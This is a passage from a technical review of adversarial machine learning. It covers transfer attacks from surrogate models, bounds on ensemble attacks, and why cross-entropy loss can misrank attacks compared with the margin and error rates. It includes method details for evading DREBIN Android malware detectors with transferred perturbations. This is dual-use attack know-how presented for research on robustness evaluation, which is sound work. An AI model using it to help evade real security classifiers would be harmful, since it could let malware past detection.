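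For the digits, they trained classifiers to tell eights from nines in MNIST, using six learning algorithms: linear support vector machines (SVMs), SVMs with curved boundaries, logistic regression, ridge regression, small neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each algorithm had a high-complexity version and a low-complexity one, which had a stronger penalty on complicated solutions or, for the forests, shallower trees. In each of ten repetitions, they trained the targets on 5,900 digits and the surrogates on a different 5,900, then attacked 1,000 test digits with ℓ2 budgets of up to 5. The attacks took many steps, and for nonlinear models they also started from a second point, chosen to be as close as the budget allowed to a random digit of the opposite class. Forests have no gradient, so they served only as targets.

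Direct attacks supported the claim about gradient size. For every algorithm that could be attacked directly, the low-complexity version had smaller gradients and a lower error rate under attack at a budget of 1. The p-values were all below 0.01, which, with ten repetitions and a two-sided test, requires the same result in all ten. The repetitions reused the same pool of digits, however, so they were not fully independent. The comparison works only within an algorithm. The high-complexity logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all but was not the most vulnerable, which is unsurprising because doubling every score doubles the gradient without changing any answer.

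On average, attacks transferred better from low-complexity surrogates than from high-complexity ones. Surrogates whose loss varied more across ten training sets were also less effective. Cutting the surrogate's training data to 20% made little difference for low-complexity models, so an attacker could succeed with a fairly small sample of similar data.

To test alignment, they averaged the cosine over unmodified test digits for each pair of models and compared it with two other measures. The first was the correlation between the perturbations that the attack built on the surrogate and on the target. The second was the target's error rate under the transferred attack divided by its error rate under the direct attack. Both rose with the cosine, and the relationships were statistically significant. The cosine is therefore a useful guide to transfer that can be computed without running an attack.

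The formula predicts a ratio of loss increases, so comparing it with the error ratio tests the theory only indirectly. The two ratios can differ widely. If the direct attack raises the loss by 2 on every input and the transferred attack raises it by 0.6, the cosine is 0.3. The table shows how the error ratio in this example depends on the losses before the attack.

| Clean losses on the target | Error rate, direct attack | Error rate, transferred attack | Error ratio |
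|---|---|---|---|
| All at −1 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Spread evenly from −2 to 0 | 100% | 30% | 0.3 |
| All at −0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The error ratio equals the cosine only in the middle row. The correlation Demontis and colleagues found suggests that real clean losses are spread out enough for better alignment to produce more errors, but it does not show how many more.

The random forests are hard to explain with the theory because they have no gradient. Gradient size and alignment are therefore undefined when they are the target, yet examples from most other models fooled them at small budgets. Demontis and colleagues inspected the trees and found one that classified a digit as an eight if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002. The attack had changed that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Since an ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, it was likely to cross a threshold like this somewhere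 on each path through a tree.

The malware experiment used DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each app is described by which features it has, such as permissions and suspicious web addresses, and the classifiers used the 5,000 most informative features. The attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but could not remove any, since that might break the malware. Demontis and colleagues attacked 1,000 malicious apps and measured the evasion rate, the share that the detector classified as legitimate when it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate apps.

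That choice of false-alarm rate moves the threshold away from zero, so the sign of the loss no longer shows whether an attack succeeded. If a detector flags only apps with scores above 0.8, a malicious app with a score of 0.5 evades it even though its loss is −0.5. The definition of *T* does not include the threshold.

The results mostly agreed with those for digits. Attacks from low-complexity surrogates again transferred better, although for logistic regression and neural networks the p-value was 0.02, which corresponds to nine out of ten repetitions. The forests were much more robust this time, because an attack that changes at most 30 features is unlikely to affect every tree.

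The evidence for the third quantity, variability, is weaker than for the other two. Demontis and colleagues also studied poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data instead of the input. They defined the transferability of a poisoning attack as the target's loss on clean validation data after the attack. In digit classification, SVM surrogates with more variable losses produced better poisoning attacks. Good alignment mattered more than low variability, and the best surrogates usually had about the same complexity as the target. Low variability may therefore help only when the attack's objective is otherwise unstable.

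### Expected loss over many models

An attacker who knows nothing about the target may want an example that works on as many models as possible. Yao and colleagues formalise this by treating the target as a random draw from a distribution of models with parameters θ. The expected loss of an altered input *x* with correct label *y* is

$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

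The attacker cannot compute this expectation, so they use *N* surrogates and maximise the average loss over them:

$$L_N(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f_{\theta_i}(x), y).$$

This is an ensemble attack. Both averages are over models for a single input, unlike the averages over inputs used to report most results.

Let *x*\* be the altered input within the budget that has the highest expected loss. Yao and colleagues define the transferability error of any other altered input as its shortfall from this best one:

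$$TE(x) = L(x^*) - L(x).$$

A lower transferability error is better for the attacker, and zero is the best possible value. If the distribution of models, the budget and the loss function are fixed, *L*(*x*\*) is constant, so reducing the error is the same as raising the expected loss.

The transferability error measures how close an attack comes to the best available result, which may itself be poor. If all the models are so robust that no input within the budget fools any of them, *x*\* still has an error of zero. The error is mainly useful in proofs, because nobody can compute it for realistic networks. That would require both the expectation over all models and the best input within the budget.

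### Bounding the shortfall

Suppose there are only two possible altered images. Image A has an average loss of 3.0 on the surrogates and an expected loss of 2.2 over all models. Image B has an average loss of 2.6 on the surrogates and an expected loss of 2.9 over all models. The attacker picks A because it has the higher loss on the surrogates, so A's transferability error is 2.9 − 2.2 = 0.7. The attacker made this mistake because the surrogate average overestimated A's expected loss by 0.8 and underestimated B's by 0.3.

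Yao and colleagues prove that the error can never exceed twice the largest gap between the surrogate average and the expected loss. The proof starts from the fact that the attacker's choice *x* maximises the surrogate average, so *L_N*(*x*) − *L_N*(*x*\*) is zero or positive. Adding it to the transferability error can only make the total larger:

$$TE(x) \le L(x^*) - L(x) + \big[L_N(x) - L_N(x^*)\big].$$

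Rearranging the right-hand side gives one gap for each input:

$$TE(x) \le \big[L(x^*) - L_N(x^*)\big] + \big[L_N(x) - L(x)\big] \le 2\,\sup_{x'}\big|L(x') - L_N(x')\big|.$$

The supremum (sup) is the largest gap over all inputs. In the example, the two gaps sum to 1.1 and the final bound is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, both above the true error of 0.7.

The proof assumes the attacker has found the highest average loss on the surrogates within the budget. If the attack falls short of this maximum by *s*, the bound grows by up to *s*. A failed search on the surrogates can therefore leave a large transferability error even if the surrogates represent the targets perfectly.

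Yao and colleagues bound the size of the gap by adapting a method from learning theory, the study of how well a model trained on a sample of data will do on new data. Here, the surrogates are the sample and the unseen targets are the new data. The first part of the bound measures complexity. It is large if, when the surrogates are split randomly into two groups, some input can have a high loss on one group and a low loss on the other. For simple networks, they show that the upper limit of this measure falls with the number of surrogates and rises with the size of the networks' weights. The second part of the bound also falls with the number of surrogates, but rises with the dependence between them.

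They therefore recommend using more surrogates, making them more diverse, and making them simpler if the attack is overfitting to them. Other work explains the success of ensemble attacks differently. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, for example, explains it through the flatness of the loss landscape.

The bound supports the direction of this advice, but it is too loose to predict how well an attack will transfer. If the surrogates are independent and no loss exceeds β, the version that Yao and colleagues give for this case has a second part of

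$$\sqrt{\frac{36\,\beta^2}{N}\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{2}}{\delta}},$$

where 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds. With 18 surrogates and a probability of 95%, this comes to about 3.1β. The most favourable choice of a free parameter in the theorem would lower it to about 2.3β. But the transferability error can never exceed β, since losses lie between 0 and β, so the bound gives no information. The version above needs at least 171 independent surrogates before its second part falls below β. Surrogates trained for the same task are rarely independent, as Yao and colleagues point out, and dependence makes the bound looser.

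The theory also assumes that the targets come from the same distribution as the surrogates. Yao and colleagues suggest that this distribution could cover all models with low error on clean data, including surrogates and targets of different designs. The surrogates would then have to be a representative sample of all such models, and a few small networks trained by an attacker are not representative.

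### Vulnerability and diversity

Yao and colleagues also split the expected loss into two parts. They use squared error, which is the squared difference between a model's score and the correct label. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the average score over all models. Each model's difference from the label is the sum of its difference from the average score and the average score's difference from the label:

$$f_\theta(x) - y = \big[f_\theta(x) - \bar f(x)\big] + \big[\bar f(x) - y\big].$$

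After squaring and averaging over models, the cross term disappears because differences from an average cancel out. This leaves

$$L(x) = \underbrace{\big[\bar f(x) - y\big]^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[f_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

Vulnerability is the loss of a single imaginary model that gives the average score. Diversity is the variance of the scores. The transferability error is *L*(*x*\*) minus vulnerability and diversity, so an attacker can reduce it by increasing either one.

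From this, Yao and colleagues conclude that attackers should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. The formula does not establish this on its own, because its variance is over all possible targets, and the choice of surrogates changes only which altered input the attack finds. A second version of the split applies to the surrogates alone, but a high average loss on them helps the attacker only if it carries over to the targets.

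The split also fits almost any result, because any increase in expected loss must appear in at least one of the two terms. Yao and colleagues report that some researchers have improved transfer by making surrogates more diverse, and others by reducing the variance of the surrogates' gradients. They explain the disagreement as a trade-off in which one method raises diversity and the other raises vulnerability, but the split would have fit other findings equally well.

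### A higher average that fools fewer models

More seriously, the split counts disagreement between models as a gain for the attacker. The table compares three invented examples. The correct label is +1 in each, so a model is wrong if its score is negative.

| Scores | Vulnerability | Diversity | Expected loss | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 on every model | 1.44 | 0 | 1.44 | 100% |
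| +1 on half, −1 on half | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| +2.5 on every model | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 0% |

The first example fools every model by a small amount. The second leaves half the models exactly right and makes the other half badly wrong, and its expected loss is higher. If no example within the budget had a higher expected loss than the second, the second would have a transferability error of zero and the first would have an error of 0.56. An attacker with one randomly drawn target would still prefer the first, because it is certain to work and the second works half the time.

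The last row shows a separate defect of squared error. A score of +2.5 is correct and very confident, but squared error penalises it for being too far above +1. An attack that maximised squared error could therefore raise the loss by making the models more certain of the right answer.

Cross-entropy does not have that defect, but its average can still be higher for an example that fools fewer models. If every model in a two-class problem gives the correct class a probability of 0.45, all of them are wrong and the average loss is 0.80. If half give it 0.9 and half give it 0.01, only half are wrong, but the average loss is 2.36 because each fooled model has a loss of 4.61. Yao and colleagues prove a similar split into vulnerability and diversity for KL divergence, which equals cross-entropy when one class is certainly correct. Disagreement between models raises the average KL divergence too.

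### Experiments with 54 small models

Yao and colleagues tested their account on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They used six small architectures for the surrogates, three fully connected and three convolutional. They trained each architecture with every combination of three ways of transforming the training images and three strengths of weight decay, for a total of 54 models. The target was a ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network that they trained separately on each dataset.

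Yao and colleagues ran ensemble attacks for 20 steps and plotted the attack success rate, the loss and the variance of the models' predictions. On all three datasets, the success rate and the loss rose together as the attack proceeded. The variance was about a tenth of the loss. It rose and then fell on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 its direction depended on the architecture and the weight decay. They conclude that vulnerability accounts for most of the reduction in transferability error.

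Yao and colleagues do not state outright which models the plotted loss comes from, but their wording suggests the surrogates. They treat this loss as the vulnerability term and interpret a low value as a sign that the example works poorly against the ensemble. They also plot it alongside the variance between models, which a single ResNet-18 could not have. The success rate, however, is for the ResNet-18. If the loss does come from the surrogates, the plots compare surrogate loss with success on the unseen ResNet-18, and nobody measured the loss on that unseen model, which is the loss the definition uses.

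The two curves rising together would then be weak evidence. The attack works by raising the loss on the surrogates, so the loss curve should rise with almost any number of extra steps. Success on the target also usually rises as an attack moves further from the clean image. A stronger test would compare different examples after the same number of steps, to see whether those with higher expected loss fool more unseen models.

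The attack maximised cross-entropy, but the plots show squared error, the loss used in the split. The bound on transferability error assumes that the attacker maximises the loss that defines the error. An example that maximises cross-entropy need not maximise squared error, so the plots do not test the bound directly.

In another experiment, they increased the number of surrogates in the attack to up to 18, adding the fully connected networks first and then the convolutional ones. Success on the ResNet-18 rose consistently, which is good evidence for their advice to use more surrogates. The loss and the variance also rose on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but the set of models being averaged changed as surrogates were added. If the later surrogates were easier to attack, the average loss could have risen even if the examples had not improved. On CIFAR-10, the variance sometimes fell as success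 rose, and it was only about a hundredth of the loss. Little of any benefit from the extra surrogates seems to have come through the diversity term.

The two works agree that simpler surrogates often transfer better, but Yao and colleagues also found that a surrogate can be too simple. They capped the size of the surrogates' weights at different levels and measured accuracy under attack, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Averaged over the six architectures, accuracy was 92.05% with the tightest cap (0.1), 77.85% with a cap of 1 and 80.45% with the loosest (5). The simplest surrogates therefore transferred worst, probably because they had learned too little of the task. Most of the variation came from the fully connected surrogates, since accuracy never fell below 95% with convolutional ones.

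On ImageNet, they fine-tuned three surrogates with a loss that also reduced the size of their weights, then ran three existing attacks on the original and modified versions. Three of the eight models they attacked had the same architectures as the surrogates. On the other five, the modified surrogates gave a higher success rate in 14 of 15 comparisons, and the average gain over all 15 was 1.7 percentage points. The improvement may not be due to simplicity alone, since fine-tuning with a different loss changes more than the size of the weights.

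## What a loss value implies about misclassification

An example's average loss over several models can rise while fewer of them misclassify it. Loss and error can also diverge on a single model, and even on a single input. How far they diverge depends on the number of classes, so a loss high enough to guarantee an error in a two-class problem may not guarantee one on ImageNet.

### Two thresholds for a single input

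Suppose a classifier with *K* classes gives the correct class probability *p_y*, so the cross-entropy loss is −ln *p_y*. If the loss is below ln 2 (0.693), *p_y* is above one half. The other classes share less than half, so none can have a higher probability, and the classifier must be right. If the loss is above ln *K*, *p_y* is below 1/*K*, the average probability over all classes. Some other class must then be above the average, so the classifier must be wrong.

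When the loss is between the two thresholds, whether the classifier is right depends on how the rest of the probability is split among the other classes. The classifier is wrong if one other class gets all of it, and right if the other classes share it evenly.

| Classes | Always right below | Always wrong above | Undecided range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | None |
| 3 | 0.693 | 1.099 | 0.693 to 1.099 |
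| 10 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 0.693 to 2.303 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 6.908 | 0.693 to 6.908 |

The toy classifiers from the first section have three classes. With half the budget, the attack raised the surrogate's loss to 0.65, which is below ln 2, so the surrogate had to be right. With the full budget, the loss was 1.01 on the surrogate and 0.70 on the target. Both values are in the undecided range, and the surrogate was wrong while the target was right.

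The same thresholds follow from the margin, *m*. In terms of the logits, cross-entropy is

$$\ell = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{z_i - z_y}\Big).$$

The sum has *K* − 1 terms, and the largest of them is $e^{-m}$. The loss therefore lies between two limits:

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{-m}\big) \;\le\; \ell \;\le\; \ln\big(1 + (K-1)\,e^{-m}\big).$$

Setting the margin to zero gives ln 2 on the left and ln *K* on the right. The inequality also limits the margin for a given loss to a range of width ln(*K* − 1), which is 2.2 with ten classes and 6.9 with 1,000. With two classes the width is zero, so the loss determines the margin exactly.

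The loss leaves out the strength of the top competing label. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) points out that an attack on the margin combines two cross-entropy attacks, one away from the correct label and one towards the top competing label. The margin equals the loss on the competing label minus the loss on the correct label. For the toy surrogate after the attack, this is 0.61 − 1.01 = −0.40.

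### Upper bounds for the defender and the attacker

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, turn this gap into a general objection to attacks that maximise cross-entropy. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, includes the same argument. It starts from the fact that cross-entropy gives an upper bound on error. If the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

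$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{\ell}{\ln 2},$$

because a wrong answer has a loss of at least ln 2 and no loss is negative. (Robey and colleagues leave out the division by ln 2, which is correct only for logarithms to base 2, but their argument does not depend on it.)

This bound is useful to someone who wants few errors. If training brings the average loss down to 0.07, the error rate can be at most about 10%. An attacker wants more errors, but increasing the loss only raises the upper bound on the error rate. The error rate itself can stay at zero even when the loss becomes large.

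Robey and colleagues compare two possible outputs of a classifier with 1,000 classes. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.0011, one other class 0.0009 and the remaining 998 classes 0.001 each, so the classifier is right even though its cross-entropy loss is 6.81. The second gives the correct class 0.4999 and a single wrong class 0.5001, so the classifier is wrong even though its loss is only 0.69. An attacker who could reach either output and chose the one with the higher loss would fail to cause a misclassification.

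The example proves the problem can occur, but not that it is common. A trained network probably rarely spreads its probability so evenly over 1,000 classes. The first output is also very close to an error, with a margin of only about 0.1.

The paper's second example is stronger because it specifies the whole classifier. The input has two values, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the logits for the three classes are −*x*₂, −*x*₁ and *x*₁. The first class is correct, and the clean input (0, −1) gives logits of 1, 0 and 0. The attacker can move the input by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.8. Increasing *x*₂ lowers the correct class's logit, while changing *x*₁ raises one wrong class's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount.

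| Input | Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (0, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 1.00 | Right |
| Highest cross-entropy: (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 0.20 | Right |
| Lowest margin: (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | −0.13 | Wrong |

Cross-entropy is highest when the whole budget goes to *x*₂, but this leaves the two wrong classes tied and the correct class ahead. Dividing the budget equally between *x*₁ and *x*₂ causes an error at a lower loss. Even a search that finds the maximum loss therefore misses an adversarial example here, whereas the failures in the section on why researchers use loss happened because the search stopped short of the maximum or went in a poor direction.

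A practical attack might do better than a perfect search for the highest loss. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) describes an attack that uses a smooth loss to choose each step but keeps any misclassified input it finds along the way. In the three-class example, the classifier is wrong on about 5% of the inputs within the budget, so an attack with many random starting points would probably find one of them.

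### What the bound guarantees for training

If the highest loss within the budget is below ln 2, no allowed change can cause an error, so the highest loss bounds the worst-case error from above. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far when they also argue that, because standard adversarial training uses examples that maximise the wrong quantity, it has no guarantee of improving robustness. In practice the guarantee is weak because an attack may not find the highest loss.

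The model with the lowest loss under attack may not have the lowest error under attack. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, study when a stand-in loss avoids this problem. They call a loss consistent if minimizing it under attack also minimizes error under attack, whatever the data distribution. (This differs from the property of attack losses that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues call consistency.) Many common losses are consistent in ordinary classification, but far fewer are when an attacker can change the inputs.

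*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) reports that, for linear classifiers, no convex loss is calibrated to the error under attack, so minimising such a loss need not minimise that error. Convex losses include two-class cross-entropy. In the paper's illustration, a classifier trained with a convex loss makes fewer mistakes on clean data than one trained with a calibrated, non-convex loss, but more mistakes under attack. Robey and colleagues note that a later paper by Awasthi and colleagues challenges the general claim. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) proves bounds that cover convex losses but depend on the data distribution.

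These results concern two-class problems, where the cross-entropy on any single input always falls as the margin rises, so the difficulty has a different cause than in the three-class example. It matters only when no model can bring the loss under attack close to zero, because a loss near zero implies an error near zero.

To test their view, Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with examples that minimise the margin, while still adjusting the weights to lower cross-entropy. They compared this method with standard adversarial training, using ten attack steps for both. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy across five attacks.

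| Training examples | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cross-entropy | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| Lowest margin | 44.32% | 44.12% |

The standard model became less robust as training continued, a problem known as robust overfitting, while the margin-trained model's robustness barely changed. This favors margin training if training runs to the end. With early stopping, the two models differed by only 0.68 points, so the mismatch between loss and error did not make standard adversarial training ineffective.

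### Attacking the margin instead

The objection to cross-entropy does not apply to two-class problems, where the loss is exactly ln(1 + *e*^(−*m*)) for margin *m* and so always rises as the margin falls. The input within the budget that has the highest cross-entropy therefore also has the lowest margin, and it is an adversarial example if any input within the budget is.

With more classes, the attacker can optimise the margin directly. For each wrong class *j*, Robey and colleagues look for the perturbation that maximises $z_j - z_y$, then keep the best result over all the classes. If the largest difference is positive, the model misclassifies the perturbed input, and if it is negative, no adversarial example exists within the budget. This problem has the same solutions as maximising the count of errors, so it is not an approximation. The method assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum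 for each class, which is still hard to do in a deep network.

Treating the classes separately makes the search easier but does not change the maximum. Croce and Hein had already pointed out that the highest value of the ordinary margin loss, $\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$, is positive whenever an adversarial example exists. But the wrong class with the highest logit near the starting point may not be able to overtake the correct class anywhere within the perturbation budget. An attack that keeps targeting that class can get stuck, even if a class with a lower initial logit could have overtaken the correct one in another direction.

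Gowal and colleagues show this with a linear classifier that has one input value and three classes. One wrong class overtakes the correct class if the input decreases far enough, while the other gets closer as the input increases but never overtakes it. An attack on the ordinary margin goes the wrong way from half the starting points. With two random starts it succeeds 75% of the time, while an attack that tries each wrong class once always succeeds. They then generated a million random linear classifiers of this kind. The ordinary attack with two starts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an adversarial example, and on 92.39% of those where only one wrong class could win.

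The class-by-class method, MultiTargeted, provably finds the best attack with one run per wrong class when the model is linear and the set of allowed inputs is convex. Each difference between two logits is then linear, so every local maximum is also a global maximum. Results on deep networks, which are not linear, were mixed. The table compares MultiTargeted with the best ordinary multi-step attack found by tuning, using the same number of gradient computations.

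| Model attacked | Accuracy, ordinary attack | Accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST model from Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, another defence | 53.70% | 53.07% |

MultiTargeted was stronger on both CIFAR-10 models but slightly weaker on MNIST. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST model was much less linear around each image, which made extra random starts more useful than choosing a target class. Small differences like these can still affect which defence looks better. On ImageNet, two versions of a network, one with extra layers to remove noise, appeared to differ in robustness under the ordinary attack but were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

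Robey and colleagues call their version BETA, for "best targeted attack". They tested it on nine highly ranked CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with a budget of 8/255. BETA used 30 steps and one start per class, while AutoAttack used four attacks with 100 steps and five restarts. Accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack, which is 3 to 17 images if they used the full test set of 10,000. BETA was 5.11 times faster on average.

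This is good evidence that an attack on the margin can nearly match AutoAttack with less computation. AutoAttack already includes a class-by-class attack on a rescaled margin, so the result is not evidence that cross-entropy was limiting AutoAttack. Robey and colleagues also ran the rescaled-margin attack on its own for 30 steps, and it was slightly stronger than BETA on eight of the nine classifiers and tied with it on the other.

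Croce and Hein's results give a better idea of how much the choice of loss matters. Among the CIFAR-10 classifiers they tested at 8/255, the ten most robust were between 0.5 and 3.9 points more accurate under the cross-entropy attack than under the class-by-class attack. Even this range may exaggerate the effect of the loss, because the class-by-class attack ran nine searches per image and the cross-entropy attack ran one. In the worst case, a defence had an accuracy of 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the class-by-class attack. A gap this large probably comes from vanishing gradients, which can make a search fail whether or not its loss agrees with the error.

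The gap was not especially large with 1,000 classes either, even though the undecided range is much wider. On the one ImageNet classifier that Croce and Hein tested under an ℓ∞ budget, accuracy was 31.0% under the cross-entropy attack and 27.7% under the class-by-class attack.

A loss that agrees perfectly with the error is not always the easiest to maximize. Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin performed equally well on most models. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin was the most reliable single loss on average, but worse than cross-entropy on some models. Using cross-entropy for part of a run and a margin loss for the rest was always stronger than either alone, and lowered average accuracy by a further 1.05 or 1.39 points, depending on the version of the margin.

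Cross-entropy also has an advantage when a classifier's answer varies from run to run. A barely negative margin may become positive on the next run, so the attacker benefits from lowering the correct class's probability further. Croce and Hein tested six classifiers with a random component, three of them at two budgets. The cross-entropy attack beat the rescaled-margin attack in all nine tests, by 0.6 to 5.4 points.

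### From mean loss to error rate

The thresholds for a single input also limit the error rate over many inputs. Averaging the inequality error ≤ ℓ/ln 2 over all of them gives

$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; \frac{\bar{\ell}}{\ln 2}.$$

A mean loss of 0.05 means the error rate is at most 7.2%. Once the mean reaches ln 2, the limit is 100% or more, so it gives no information.

A lower limit requires an extra assumption, which is that no loss exceeds some value *M*. Let *e* be the error rate. Each correctly classified input has a loss of at most ln *K*, and each misclassified input has a loss of at most *M*, so

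$$\bar{\ell} \;\le\; (1-e)\ln K + eM.$$

If the mean loss is above ln *K*, rearranging gives

$$e \;\ge\; \frac{\bar{\ell} - \ln K}{M - \ln K}.$$

With ten classes, a mean loss of 4.0 and a highest loss *M* of 10, at least 22% of the inputs must be misclassified. If *M* is 100, that minimum falls to 1.7%. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so if *M* is unknown, even a very high mean shows only that at least one input is misclassified.

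*A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (2018) has the same problem in ordinary classification. It uses cross-entropy as an upper bound on error but has no matching lower bound, so it cannot prove that a network with lower cross-entropy than another makes fewer errors.

When the mean lies between ln 2 and ln *K*, neither limit constrains the error rate. For example, a 1,000-class model with a mean loss of 3.0 under attack could have a loss of exactly 3.0 on every image, which means it gives the correct class a probability of about 0.05. The model is right on every image if the other 999 classes share the remaining 0.95 evenly, since each then has less than 0.001. It is wrong on every image if a single wrong class has all of the remaining 0.95. A mixture of the two cases can produce any error rate in between, up to rounding to a whole number of images.

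The case with no errors is unlikely for a real classifier, since it requires the model's predictions to be uncertain in the same way for every image. In practice, a mean loss of 3.0 probably means many errors, but inferring this requires knowing how such models usually behave as well as the loss.

### A higher mean with fewer errors

An attack can have a much higher mean loss than another and still cause far fewer errors. Suppose two attacks alter the same 100 images for a ten-class model. Attack A causes a loss of 20 on 20 images and 0.1 on the other 80. Attack B causes a loss of 1.5 on every image, because the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.22, and it gives one wrong class 0.5. Attack A has a mean loss of 4.08 and causes 20 errors, while Attack B has a mean loss of 1.5 and causes 100.

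Attack A produces a loss of 20 on 20 of 100 inputs and 0.1 on the other 80, so its mean loss is (20 × 20 + 80 × 0.1)/100 = 4.08 and its error rate is 20%. Attack B has a mean loss of 1.5 and an error rate of 100%. By mean loss, A is nearly three times as strong as B, although B causes five times as many misclassifications.

The limits above are consistent with both results but do not show the reversal. For A, with the highest loss of 20 as *M*, they guarantee an error rate of at least 10%. They allow any error rate for B.

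*Tighter bounds lead to improved classifiers* (2016) attributes the problem in ordinary training to cross-entropy giving too much weight to misclassified examples far from the decision boundary. It analyses a classifier that chooses its answer at random according to its probabilities, for which the chance of an error on one input is exactly 1 − *e*^(−ℓ), so there is no undecided range. Mean loss can still rank attacks in the opposite order to their error rates. With the probabilities above, this classifier would be wrong about 28% of the time under attack A and 78% under attack B.

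In an ordinary attack, each image gets its own perturbation, so raising the loss on one image does not prevent the attacker from raising it on another. The mean loss may misrepresent the result, but it does not affect which perturbation the attacker chooses for each image. With a universal perturbation, the attacker must add the same pattern to every image, so raising the mean may require accepting a lower loss on some images to get an even higher loss on others.

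An attacker can get a higher mean loss from very confident errors on a few images than from less confident errors on many. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) calls this a "winner-takes-all tendency". *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme case, in which a single misclassified image sends the average loss to infinity.

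Misclassified inputs can also change the mean loss during training. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) measured an ordinary network's test loss separately on correctly classified and misclassified inputs. After the 150th pass through the training data, the average test loss rose sharply. All of the increase came from misclassified inputs, as the network became more confident in its wrong answers. The loss on correctly classified inputs kept falling.

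*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found something similar in adversarial training. After the first cut in the learning rate, both the loss and the error rate under attack began to rise on test images. The main cause was extremely high loss on images that the model already misclassified without an attack, although robustness also declined on the others. Mean loss, like a success rate computed over all inputs, therefore includes mistakes that the attack did not cause. The problem is worse for mean loss because one such image can have an extremely high loss, whereas it adds only one error to the success rate.

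### Medians, histograms, caps and paired differences

Other summaries of the same losses can reduce these problems. The table applies several of them to attacks A and B.

| Summary | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20% | 100% |
| Mean loss | 4.08 | 1.50 |
| Median loss | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| Share of losses above ln 2 | 20% | 100% |
| Share of losses above ln 10 | 20% | 0% |
| Mean with a cap of 9 | 1.88 | 1.50 |
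| Mean with a cap of 1.61 | 0.40 | 1.50 |

The median ranks the attacks correctly here because a few extreme losses cannot move it. A median below ln 2 guarantees that the model correctly classifies at least half the inputs, and a median above ln *K* guarantees that it misclassifies at least half. But the median is insensitive to changes in fewer than half the inputs. If A had fooled the model on 49 images instead of 20, its median would still be 0.10.

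A histogram of the losses puts bounds on the error rate, which must be at least the share of losses above ln *K* and at most the share at or above ln 2. For A, both shares are 20%, so the error rate is exactly 20%. For B, the shares are 0% and 100%, so the histogram doesn't narrow down the error rate at all. No other summary of the losses would help, because all of B's losses are in the undecided range.

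A cap replaces every loss above a chosen value with that value. Mummadi and colleagues used a cap of −ln 0.2, or 1.61, in their attacks on universal robustness, so the attacker gained nothing by lowering the correct class's probability below 0.2. Shafahi and colleagues tested different caps in an attack on Inception v3, which lowered accuracy more with a cap of 9 than with no cap. This result supports the argument that extreme losses were distorting the search.

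The best cap depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a cap of 9 is above ln *K*, so an image stops contributing to the attack only after the model has misclassified it. With ten classes, the same cap is too high to correct the ranking of A and B, which would need a cap below 7.1. A cap of 1.61 does correct it, but it is below ln 10. An image could reach that cap while the model still classifies it correctly, with a probability of 0.2 for the correct class and about 0.09 for each of the others, and the attacker would then have no reason to keep changing it.

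Pairing the results by image shows which images cause a difference in mean loss. Attack B's loss is 1.4 higher than A's on 80 images and 18.5 lower on the other 20. A's mean loss is 2.58 higher only because of those 20 images, all of which B also fools. Pairing can also reduce sampling error, as it does for success rates.

Paired losses can still mislead if most of the changes don't cause misclassifications. An attack that raised the loss from 0.1 to 0.3 on 99 images would win 99 of 100 comparisons without causing an error on any of those images. Pairing the margins avoids this because a change of sign shows which images each attack caused the model to misclassify. Computing the margins requires only the logits used to compute the loss.

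## Comparing losses across models and loss functions

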